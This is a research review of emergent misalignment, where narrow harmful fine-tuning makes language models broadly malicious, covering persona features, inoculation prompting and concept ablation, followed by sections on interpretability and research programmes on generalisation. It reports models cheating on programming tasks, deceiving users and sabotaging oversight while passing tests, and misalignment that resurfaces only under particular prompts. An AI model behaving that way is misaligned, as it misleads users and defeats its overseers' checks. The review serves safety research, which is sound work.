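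Misalignment also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers. Unlike example answers, a reward gives the model no malicious text to imitate. The researchers suggest that such a weak signal is enough because the model already represents the broader behaviour. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in some of the reasoning the model wrote before answering.

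These results show that persona features can control misalignment, but not whether fine-tuning has to use them. Nadaf tested this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model. Before any harmful fine-tuning, he ran the same response through the model twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected the described speaker. He repeated this in four domains and kept four directions per domain, out of 5,120 dimensions. The resulting subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 expected for random subspaces.

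He then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice while removing the persona subspace from its activations. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the operation is

$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h.$$

Removing the persona subspace throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers on a broad set of questions from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model at increasing strengths raised misalignment from 0% to 45.4%, while adding a random vector of the same length had no effect.

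This is stronger evidence than steering a finished model, because Nadaf chose the subspace before fine-tuning and removed it during training. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score for following the narrow training fell from 0.902 to 0. The intervention may therefore have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character, rather than the link between the narrow training and behaviour on other tasks. Removing the subspace from a misaligned model while it answered eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, so either other mechanisms contribute or intervening after training is less effective.

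His evidence on the author's intent is also mixed. The first training step on insecure code raised the relative probability of misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the educational version did. After full training, however, the insecure models gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, and the educational models 4.5–8.0%. This smaller model's behaviour therefore didn't show the difference between insecure and educational training that defines the phenomenon in GPT-4o.

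### Web documents about villains

If persona features exist before fine-tuning, the model presumably learned them from its earlier training data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) first confirmed that such features control misalignment in four open models. One feature in Gemma 3 27B responds to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Steering with randomly chosen features almost never had this effect.

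They then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the important features. Many described villains, domination or abuse, while others shared only a sarcastic tone. The search shows which documents activate the features, but not whether the models learned the features from them. To test whether the documents could cause misalignment, the team paired them with suitable user prompts and fine-tuned on the pairs. The highest misalignment rate was 4.58%, and in that case 32% of the answers were incoherent.

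The misalignment rate rose further when GPT-4o-mini used the same documents as inspiration for new pairs of instructions and responses. After fine-tuning on these pairs, Gemma 3 gave 10.42% misaligned answers, with under 10% incoherent. Pairs inspired by random documents produced 3.96% at the same learning rate, so the villainous content mattered as well as the way it was written. The human-written documents also came with user prompts, so adding a prompt evidently isn't enough to explain the increase. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant role instead of creating a new one. A fan page about a villain shows how the villain talks without presenting the assistant as that villain.

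### Is the general solution easier to learn?

Persona features explain what could spread but not why training doesn't confine it to the narrow task. According to several later papers, Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that training reaches broad misalignment more easily than misalignment in one domain. This resembles the circuit-efficiency explanation of grokking, in which training favours whichever solution fits the data with smaller parameters.

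A toy calculation shows how a shared feature could make the general solution cheaper. Let $s$ be the weight on a persona feature that affects every domain, $k$ the strength of that feature in the existing model, and $n$ a weight that affects only the training domain. Harmfulness is $ks+n$ in the training domain and $ks$ everywhere else. If fine-tuning has to raise harmfulness in the training domain to 3, the solution with the smallest $s^2+n^2$ has

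$$ks = \frac{3k^2}{k^2+1}, \qquad n = \frac{3}{k^2+1}.$$

With $k=1$, half of the harmfulness spreads to other domains. With $k=3$, 2.7 of the 3 units spread, and $s^2+n^2$ is 0.9, compared with 9 for a solution that uses only $n$. On this picture, the persona explanation and the ease explanation are compatible, because a strong existing feature keeps $s^2+n^2$ small for the general solution. Nadaf makes the same connection.

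A solution might also be easy to reach if the loss barely constrains some directions in parameter space, as in the flat valleys that lower the local learning coefficient. Nadaf looked for such a direction among the weight changes shared by misaligned models and found none. The loss he measured rose quadratically in every direction he tested, and about seven times as steeply in total as for a matched random set. So if the general solution is easy to reach in this model, it isn't because the loss leaves the relevant weights unconstrained.

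### Similarity to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from similar inputs. They took 822 prompts from real conversations with chatbots and measured how far each one was from the fine-tuning data, as represented by the model before fine-tuning:

$$d(x) = 1-\cos\big(h(x),\mu\big),$$

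where $h(x)$ is the activation vector at the end of prompt $x$ and $\mu$ is the average vector for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the more distant prompts elicited less harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. These figures describe averages over groups of up to 20 prompts at the best-performing layer, so they overstate how well distance predicts the answer to any one prompt.

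Format affected similarity too. The team changed the format of training data but kept the content, for example by turning bad medical advice into Python functions that returned the advice. These changes reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. A theory based only on the harmful content would not predict this.

They also object to the explanation that the model switches to an evil persona. When they told four models to be evil in a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation), the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.08. For fine-tuned versions of the same models, it was −0.75. A complete change of character should affect distant prompts as much as near ones, but the fine-tuned models tended to be less harmful on distant prompts.

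This rules out a simple version of the persona explanation, but fine-tuning could strengthen a persona feature more in contexts that resemble the training data. Distance from the training data would then predict where misalignment appears, and the feature would help explain why the answers are malicious instead of merely wrong. Similarity alone also doesn't easily explain why adding a teaching purpose to the coding requests, as in the educational control, nearly eliminated the misalignment in GPT-4o. The change presumably doesn't move the requests much further from questions about dictators. Comparing the two datasets' distances from those questions would test this directly.

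Distance also failed to predict the effects of small changes to a prompt, such as paraphrasing it or adding a random token at the end. Li and colleagues got better predictions from a direction fitted to the harmfulness scores of fine-tuned models, with correlations of 0.33–0.75. However, this method requires measuring the fine-tuned model first.

### Collapse of the persona model

Fine-tuning might also damage the model's ability to keep personas distinct. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) asked four models to answer 30 questions about moral values, on a scale from 0 to 5, while playing 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. Each character answered every question ten times. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code.

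Repeated answers by the same character also became less consistent. Measured consistency fell by an average of 75% after insecure fine-tuning and by 60% after secure fine-tuning, so most of this instability came from fine-tuning in general. None of the models became detectably less accurate on a test of general knowledge, so the changes don't reflect a broad loss of ability.

To look inside Qwen3-235B, Costa and Vicente measured how many directions carry the variation among the activations for 1,000 personas. Their measure is the participation ratio,

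$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. If four directions carry equal variance, the ratio is 4. If one of them carries seven times as much as each of the others, it is about 1.9. Moving all the personas the same distance towards villainy would leave it unchanged. In the final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after insecure fine-tuning than before. The change was about 7 percentage points worse than after secure fine-tuning, but averaged over all layers the difference was only half a point.

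Some collapse seems to accompany emergent misalignment, but there is little evidence that it causes the harmful answers. Confusing one character with another would make answers less consistent, but not necessarily malicious. Costa and Vicente accept that a shift towards a darker persona can happen alongside collapse. To test the two separately, they propose adding a training objective during harmful fine-tuning that preserves the model's in-character answers to questionnaires. If the assistant still became malicious, collapse would not be necessary for emergent misalignment.

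### One shared direction or several?

Studies disagree most about whether different kinds of bad data produce the same internal change. Nadaf compared three models fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. Their activations shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random controls. Li and colleagues also found high similarity between models trained on medical and financial advice, averaging 0.77 in the Olmo model. But the similarity between models trained on medical advice and those trained on insecure code was −0.04.

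In the model trained on medical advice, subtracting its own misalignment direction lowered misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, but subtracting the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. So no single misalignment direction works for every dataset in this model.

The two sets of results are consistent for advice but not for code. In the untouched Qwen model, Nadaf's persona subspace for code overlapped heavily with those for other domains, but he found it by describing a reckless speaker, not by training on insecure code. A model could have a shared representation of reckless authors that fine-tuning on code hardly uses. Repeating his removal experiment on a model strongly misaligned by training on insecure code would help test this.

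He also tested the inference account by spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four domains. Consistent evidence from several domains should reveal more about the author than the same amount from one. The mixture did raise the probability of misaligned answers by more than expected from its parts, but the extra was only about a tenth of the total. When he also counted changes in the probability of aligned answers, one of his two comparisons reversed. The actual rate of misaligned answers didn't reliably exceed the average for single domains, so the experiment only weakly supports the account.

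### How the questions affect the rate

Betley and colleagues' model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they had chosen in advance. A rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the questions, and Nadaf declines to compare his own rates across different question sets. Researchers also use different judges. Wang and colleagues used a stricter judge than the original study and didn't count a wish for more power as misaligned unless the answer was malicious or promoted something illegal or unethical.

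Even the exact wording of the questions affects the results. When Li and colleagues added random tokens to the eight questions, which left their meaning almost unchanged, the average harmfulness of the answers varied by 52–74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. Their judge's scores correlated only at about 0.6 with human ratings.

A score of zero can also be misleading. A model that Wang and colleagues had trained to cheat on programming tasks scored 0% on their main test for misalignment, but it was more likely than before to deceive users and sabotage oversight. Its toxic persona feature was also more active. When they trained models on a mix of good and bad data, this feature became more active with as little as 5% bad data, but misaligned answers appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature may therefore give an early warning, at least for kinds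 of misalignment researchers already know how to recognise.

### Removing concepts during fine-tuning

Developers want a model to learn the intended lesson without the unintended one. Patterning changes the mix of training examples to try to achieve this. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, instead changes the model's activations during training. It compares the original and fine-tuned models to find directions in the activations for the unwanted concept, then removes those directions while fine-tuning again, so that training can't rely on them. According to Nadaf, it reduced misalignment about tenfold.

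A developer must first produce a misaligned model to find the directions. Nadaf's version avoids this by using the original model, but in his experiments the intended behaviour disappeared too. That may be acceptable when the narrow behaviour is harmful, but not when a developer wants to keep a useful skill.

Similar methods have failed or backfired, so even small details of the intervention can change what a model learns. Nadaf describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt that pushed activations away from the persona direction during training instead of removing the direction. Misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, possibly because training compensated for the push. In other studies he recounts, models learned new directions for a trait when researchers penalised the old ones.

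Reversing the misalignment afterwards is easier, at least on the usual questions. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment fell to 0.1%. Using the same number of examples of good health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%. The model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the broad misalignment can nearly disappear while some of the narrow behaviour remains.

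### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, but leaves the training answers unchanged. Developers omit the instruction when they use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths problems whose answers were always in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered other questions in English but still often used capitals.

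Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. In the standard loss for predicting tokens, the gradient on the correct token's score is $p-1$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.95, the gradient's size falls from 0.99 to 0.05. The capitals remain surprising, so training still changes the model to produce them.

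The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data greatly reduced it in models trained on insecure code, cheating on tasks, or unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In each case the model still learned the narrow behaviour. The last result is surprising because such tastes are harmless. Tan and colleagues suggest that the data still imply a malicious speaker to the model, and that the instruction accounts for this apparent malice.

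Inoculation depends on the content of the instruction. A prompt about hidden errors in code reduced misalignment, but a similarly worded placebo that didn't mention errors did not. In another experiment, Qwen2.5-7B learned that a character named Bob speaks Spanish and one named Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as asking for Spanish directly, while "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than asking for capitals. This suggests that inoculation relies on what the model already associates with the prompt, though nobody can fully predict the effect.

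Inoculation has side effects. In GPT-4.1, inoculating against Spanish also made the model worse at learning to write in capitals, though this didn't happen in Qwen. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on a signal that favoured playful and brief answers. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model kept nearly all of the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. They also observed over-inoculation, where the prompt elicits more of a trait than the training signal favours, so training pushes the trait below its original level.

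A more serious problem is that the unwanted behaviour may still be there. Tan and colleagues found that some system prompts could easily bring it back, including a short one that was about writing code and didn't mention malice. In a 2026 study, which Nadaf cites, Dubiński and colleagues also report that after common interventions, emergent misalignment can remain but appear only in particular contexts.

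Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern in models trained on the educational version of the insecure code, which was the original control. These models showed little misalignment by default but some under certain prompts. The teaching context seems to work as an inoculation prompt. It may have tied the malicious behaviour to a context absent from the standard questions, so the model could have learned the behaviour even though it showed almost no misalignment on those questions.

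## Do findings about one network hold for others, and for larger ones?

Most findings about the insides of networks come from one network or a handful, and they may not hold for others. Adding a teaching context to insecure code nearly eliminated emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but not in the smaller Qwen model that Nadaf trained. Two networks can also share representations but use different circuits. The clock and pizza networks, for example, both place numbers on circles but add them differently. A method that works on small networks can be less useful on large ones, as with the local learning coefficient, which added little information beyond ordinary curvature in Pythia-1B.

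### Comparing representations

The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, predicts that different networks represent inputs in more similar ways as they get larger and train on more data. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) points out that if the hypothesis is right, larger and better language models might also converge on similar mechanisms.

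Testing this requires a measure of similarity, and comparing activations number by number doesn't work. In Chawla and colleagues' Othello network, the board directions for two vocabularies looked unrelated until a rotation aligned them. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the relations among inputs instead. One such measure uses nearest neighbours. For each of $n$ inputs, find the $k$ others with the most similar activations in network A, do the same in network B, and average the overlap:

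$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

Suppose the three nearest neighbours of "cat" are "dog", "lion" and "mouse" in network A, and "dog", "lion" and "car" in network B. Two of the three match, so this word contributes 2/3 to the similarity score. The networks can have different numbers of dimensions. One can even process photographs and the other text, as long as each photograph has a caption.

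Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses all the similarities rather than just the nearest. After subtracting the average activation vector, it lists the similarity of every pair of inputs in a table, $K$ for one network and $L$ for the other, and compares the tables:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

This score can be high for networks that have nothing in common. If both networks' activations were independent random noise in $d$ dimensions, the score on $n$ inputs would be about $d/(d+n)$, which is 0.80 for 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 inputs. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so both tables would show each input as similar only to itself. Larger networks usually have more dimensions, so the score on a fixed set of inputs could rise with size even if the networks weren't converging.

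The nearest-neighbour score doesn't depend on the number of dimensions in this way. By chance it would be $k/(n-1)$ on average, which is 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,000 inputs, but 50% for 10 neighbours among 21. For either measure, researchers can shuffle the inputs of one network, recompute the score and count only the excess over the shuffled result.

Shuffling doesn't remove every false match. Two language models might both group sentences by length, which would give them many shared neighbours even if they represented meaning differently. They also train on overlapping web text, so their similarity may reflect how people write rather than what the world is like, as in Williams's example of colour words. A similarity score also can't show whether either network uses what the two have in common.

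### The same picture from different parts

Networks that produce the same outputs can also differ in how orderly their internal representations are. In 2025, Kumar and colleagues named this concern "fractured entangled representation", using evidence from networks that generate images.

To see what "fractured" and "entangled" could mean, imagine two networks that draw the same face by taking the coordinates $(x,y)$ of a point and returning its brightness. The face is symmetrical about the line $x=0$. Network A computes $|x|$ first and then uses one set of parameters to draw an eye, which appears on both sides. Network B has separate parameters for each eye. The two pictures are identical at every point, but if we increase a parameter for eye size, both eyes grow in A and only one grows in B. B's representation of eyes is fractured because it stores the same thing twice in unconnected pieces.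 If the parameter also darkened the background, the representation would be entangled as well.

No test of the finished picture could reveal this difference, and it doesn't matter to someone who only wants the picture. But it could matter if training continues. A few examples of faces with larger left eyes would probably lead A to enlarge both eyes, while B might change only the left. Whether that makes A better depends on whether the designer wanted symmetry.

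Findings about image networks may not hold for language models. A network that draws one picture has no new pictures to generalise to, but a language model has to handle varied text, which may favour shared parts over separate copies. The training data probably matter too, as they did for the taxi networks' maps, so neither orderly, shared structure nor hidden disorder seems to be the general rule.

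### What makes two circuits the same?

For circuits, it is harder to decide what counts as a match. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so if the first head in layer 3 of one model does a particular job, there is no reason to expect the first head in layer 3 of another model to do it too. Trott proposes five ways in which circuits might correspond, and applies most of them to induction heads.

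| Kind of correspondence | Two circuits match if they... | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | meet the same definition of what they do | appear in models of various sizes |
| Developmental | form at similar points in training | follow similar trajectories |
| Positional | sit at similar depths | tend to sit at similar relative depths |
| Relational | interact with other components in the same way | work with a head that attends to the previous token |
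| Configurational | occupy similar regions or shapes in weight space | – |

On Trott's account, only the functional match is strictly necessary. The others add information and raise confidence that two circuits are alike in more than their effect.

Trott also suggests that the best candidates for mechanisms that recur are those that work on sequences of tokens, the units the model handles, and plainly help it predict the next token. A mechanism is a better candidate if its simple operation might extend to something more abstract, as when an induction head matches similar tokens rather than identical ones. A circuit for sarcasm would be less promising, because people defined sarcasm without reference to tokens.

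He tested the idea on an even simpler component, the 1-back head, which attends to the token just before the current one. If $A_h(i,j)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from token $i$ to token $j$, its score on a sentence of $n$ tokens is

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}A_h(i,i-1).$$

A score of 0.9 means that an attention head puts, on average, 90% of its attention on the previous token. Trott measured this score in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using nine random seeds of each size and 16 checkpoints from training.

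Strong 1-back attention emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in models of every size. One curve, fitted to all 36 models with the training step as its only input, explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score. In larger models the score began rising somewhat earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. The heads' location was much less regular than their timing. In the smallest models, they formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and depth varied even more between sizes.

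Trott also correlated the trajectories of every pair of models. The average correlation was 0.99 between models of the same size trained from different seeds, and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Pairs of larger models correlated more strongly, which he calls possibly consistent with the Platonic hypothesis. I put little weight on these correlations, because any two curves that stay low and then rise at about the same time will correlate strongly. All the models were also trained on the same data, and Trott measured where the heads attend but not what they contribute to predictions.

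Other work he describes covers a slightly wider range of models. Tigges and colleagues found in 2024 that several circuits develop along fairly similar trajectories in Pythia models of different sizes. Zhang and colleagues reported analogous circuits in models trained on different languages.

These regularities contrast with the question-forming models of Li and colleagues, where some seeds produced a head that attended to the main auxiliary and others did not. Training may constrain some mechanisms much more than others. Attending to the previous token helps with almost any text, so training favours it in every seed. The question-forming data fitted two rules equally well, so different seeds could learn different rules. If this explanation is right, researchers should expect the circuits that matter most for unusual inputs to be among the least likely to carry over to other networks.

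### Reading single neurons again

Some researchers now think that large models may be easier to interpret than small ones, at least when studied one neuron at a time. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire published the essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". He argues that most neurons in modern language models have one main function, and that researchers, himself included, had misread the evidence for superposition.

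Cammarata's best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. One of its neurons responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and a 2020 paper he co-wrote presented it as a mixture of unrelated concepts. He now describes it as a detector of V shapes. According to the Hindustan Times, it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. This is better evidence for the V-shape label than its fit with cats and cars alone, because the label also predicts which other images should leave the neuron inactive.

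Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts by responding to one pattern and then comes to respond to related ones. Under superposition, a neuron would instead respond to unrelated things. One neuron responded to "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another fired mostly on "pr" but also on strings of seemingly random characters in web addresses. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's explanation that the strings, once decoded, contained "pr" words. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes a further suggestion, that neurons are less like nouns than like "control flow", controlling which information passes on to the rest of the network.

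GPT-2 XL, an early language model, has 307,200 neurons. In 2023, while at OpenAI, Cammarata could interpret only about 5,200 of them (1.7%). Using newer AI tools, he now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so the small sample doesn't explain the gap. A change of standard could explain much of it, because finding a neuron's main meaning is easier than accounting for all its behaviour.

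For Qwen3-32B, a more recent model, the essay estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity, so a neuron with two different meanings can count as two clean poles. If poles were clean independently of each other, a 90% rate would mean that both poles were clean in 81% of neurons. The rise from 70% to 90% therefore doesn't show that neurons get cleaner with scale, and thezvi warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable either.

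### Is one main meaning enough?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that explaining some of what a neuron does can't guarantee that the explanation is complete. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires with a neuron for socks. Both labels would be correct, but neither would reveal the plan. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, so nobody could check every combination by hand. He also thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

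HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* notes that the essay has not been peer reviewed. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the language-model audits preliminary. He says he found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, but has left the details to a companion paper.

Independent work on neurons supports part of his case. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already reported that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are models trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from a few learned features. They measured how easy it is to tell apart the texts that activate each unit, though they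 did not set out to replicate the essay. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but noticeably worse across their full range of activation.

This result helps to reconcile Cammarata with his critics. A reader of the texts that activate a neuron most strongly will usually see one meaning, while weaker activations include others but may matter less to the output. A model that kept only the strongest neuron activations in a layer, plus a small trained correction, matched the original's predictions better than transcoders did. But Nanda worries about rare and unexpected combinations, and average agreement on predictions is weak evidence about those.

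Neurons also miss some narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski checked whether the unit chosen for it responded most strongly to a text containing that phrase. Transcoder features did so for 75.6% of the phrases, and neurons for almost none. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a newer model with many more neurons, neurons did so for 20.1%. This fits the essay's claim that bigger models learn narrower neurons, though the number of neurons in a model depends on its architecture as well as its size.

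Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are near-copies of single neurons. In the late layers of Gemma 3, the share of such features in the transcoder's dictionary rose from 5.9% in the model with 1 billion parameters to 37.1% in the one with 27 billion. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the rise in the overall share to the larger models having more neurons while the transcoders stayed the same size.

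Their work also shows that a finding can fail to hold even within one network when the tool used to study it is retrained. They trained transcoders from different random seeds and looked for matching features. With dictionaries of 32,000 features, about 94% of the features that nearly copied neurons reappeared in another run, but only about 9% of the others did. A feature that appears in one run may still carry real information, but researchers should check whether a second run also finds it before using it in a circuit.

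The rest of the network still has superposition. Each layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, which write to a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions. At most 1,600 directions in that space can be perpendicular to one another, so the neurons' outputs must overlap even if every neuron has exactly one meaning. It is also unclear how much of the mixing inside neurons comes from superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much each proposed explanation contributes in a trained model.

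## What would a research programme on generalisation look like?

Most findings about how networks generalise come from separate studies, each with its own networks, tasks and standards of evidence. Several groups have proposed programmes that would connect such studies. An early example is Marius Hobbhahn's 2022 agenda, *Science of Deep Learning*. Researchers who follow it pick a phenomenon such as grokking, state a precise hypothesis about it, try to break the hypothesis and then extend whatever survives to a new setting. Hobbhahn also proposed ways to check whether understanding has improved, such as predicting before training whether a network will learn a given property, or using only ten prompts to find the part of a network responsible for a task.

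Later programmes differ in what they study and how far they have got.

| Programme | What it studies | Main assumption | What would count as success | Largest systems so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Features and circuits in trained networks | Networks divide into parts that people can understand | A mechanism that predicts behaviour on new inputs | Partial circuits in leading language models, fuller accounts of small networks |
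| Learning mechanics | How training changes a network, mostly in terms of averages | Training follows simple mathematical laws | Accurate numerical predictions from first principles | Rules for setting learning rates in production-size models |
| Developmental work based on singular learning theory | How data and the shape of the loss produce internal structure | The Bayesian posterior is a good guide to real training | Predicting and controlling which structures form | A model with 9 billion parameters |
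| Developmental cognitive interpretability | How preferences and other motives change during training | A few such variables explain behaviour on new inputs | Predicting behaviour from a training plan | Maze agents with 4.8 million parameters |
| Generalisation propensities | Which of several possible behaviours a language model tends to learn | Researchers can measure these tendencies and change them | Reliable control over what a model learns from its data | Commercial models such as GPT-4o |

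### Reverse engineering and learning mechanics

Sharkey and colleagues describe three steps in reverse engineering a network: dividing it into parts, describing what each part does and testing the descriptions. Researchers who succeed know how the finished network works, but not necessarily why training produced that mechanism.

Simon and colleagues want a theory of the training process itself, which they call learning mechanics. They give five lines of evidence that one is emerging:

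1. Theorists can solve the training equations of some simplified networks exactly.
2. Networks become easier to analyse when theorists treat them as infinitely large. Depending on how the outputs are scaled, the features either stay almost fixed during training or adapt to the data.
3. Simple laws describe some overall results. For example, loss falls as a power of model size, data and computation.
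4. Theorists can separate the effects of many training settings. With the right scaling, developers can tune the learning rate on a narrow network and use it on a much wider one.
5. Different networks often end up alike. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

A network with two layers and no nonlinear steps illustrates the first point. Under suitable starting conditions, the strength $a$ of each pattern that the network learns grows as

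$$\dot a = 2a(s-a),$$

where $s$ measures how strongly the pattern links inputs to outputs in the data. If both patterns start at 0.001, one with $s=2$ is half learned at time 1.9, when one with $s=1$ has reached only 4% of its final strength. If ordinary networks behave similarly, a strong surface regularity could dominate early in training even when the network would eventually learn a weaker but more reliable pattern.

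Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. In this division of labour, theorists would work out when common assumptions of interpretability hold, such as that features are directions. Interpretability researchers would find phenomena for the theorists to explain, such as induction heads.

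The focus on averages is a limitation here, because a theory that predicted only the average accuracy of the hundred BERT runs would miss how much they differed on HANS. Simon and colleagues also expect their theory to break down in many small or handcrafted cases. Those are often the cases where researchers know the mechanism well enough to check a prediction about it.

### Following a network through training

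Timaeus, a research organisation launched in 2023, uses singular learning theory to connect training data and the shape of the loss to a model's behaviour. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* lists as an open question whether enough structure forms in distinct phase transitions for this approach to be useful. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes five stages in one small model. The model learned common pairs of tokens, then longer patterns, then began to form heads that attend to the previous token, and then induction heads. Researchers detected a fifth stage but could not determine its main change, so finding a transition doesn't always explain it.

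It was also unclear at first whether these methods would work on larger models. According to Ji and colleagues, researchers have since applied them to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' answers. But before Ji and colleagues studied Pythia-1B, nobody had compared the measurements at this scale with a mechanism found by other means.

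Developmental cognitive interpretability, a programme from 2026, describes networks in terms of goals, beliefs and preferences rather than circuits. It rests on four assumptions:

1. Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs has some structure.
2. A few interpretable variables capture that structure.
3. Information about training is enough to predict how those variables change, without examining the trained model.
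4. Relationships learned from some models hold for similar models with new training plans and in new situations.

Latent policy gradients, which predicted the maze agents' preferences, are the first worked example of this programme. For language models, there is some direct evidence for the first two assumptions but only indirect evidence for the other two. Even the first is uncertain, because language models can behave very differently in different contexts. If all four held, developers could forecast a model's preferences before training it.

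*Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization* proposes a more empirical approach, in which each evaluation pairs a narrow training signal with a test of some broader trait. For emergent misalignment, researchers might train a model on insecure code and then ask it questions unrelated to programming. They would repeat the evaluation after changing the training process, for example by filtering the pretraining data or using inoculation prompts.

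Measuring a model's tendencies requires no theory of its internals, so researchers can do it with models that nobody can reverse-engineer. However, these measurements don't explain what a model will learn from a new kind of signal. One commenter on the proposal doubted that work on inductive bias, which usually concerns much simpler properties, could explain high-level tendencies such as scheming. The proposal's author agreed that those properties are far from tendencies like scheming, and wants to study the high-level tendencies directly.

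### One study that combines them

Suppose researchers fine-tune a language model on questions such as "Is 17 + 25 equal to 42 or 52? I think it's 42." In every training example, the user is right and the target answer matches the user's. The model could learn to give the correct answer or to agree with the user. These two rules give different answers only when the user is wrong.

The hypothesis is that measurements of a model's internals, made only on familiar questions, can predict how it will respond to mistaken users better than simpler evidence can. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning 400 copies of a language model with about 160 million parameters, using 20 random seeds for each of 20 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and subject matter. They would keep the copies that score at least 95% on new questions of the familiar kind.

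**Internal measurements.** Before fine-tuning, researchers look for one direction in the activations that represents the correct answer and another that represents the answer the user believes, using other texts in which the two vary independently. After fine-tuning, they change the activations along each direction on familiar questions and measure how much the answer's score moves. If it moves by 3 points along the belief direction and by 1 along the truth direction, they would expect the model to agree with mistaken users. They also record the local learning coefficient and susceptibilities throughout training, to see whether these improve the forecast.

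**Forecasts from training.** Simon and colleagues cite evidence that the fine-tuning of language models is nearly linear in the parameters. If so, training on example $x'$ affects the output on question $x$ roughly in proportion to

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x'),$$

where $f$ is the model's score for an answer and the gradients come from the original model. Researchers can therefore forecast whether training on correct users will increase agreement with mistaken ones before they fine-tune anything. Someone working on developmental cognitive interpretability could make a second forecast from the training history, by estimating how much value the model places on correctness and on agreement.

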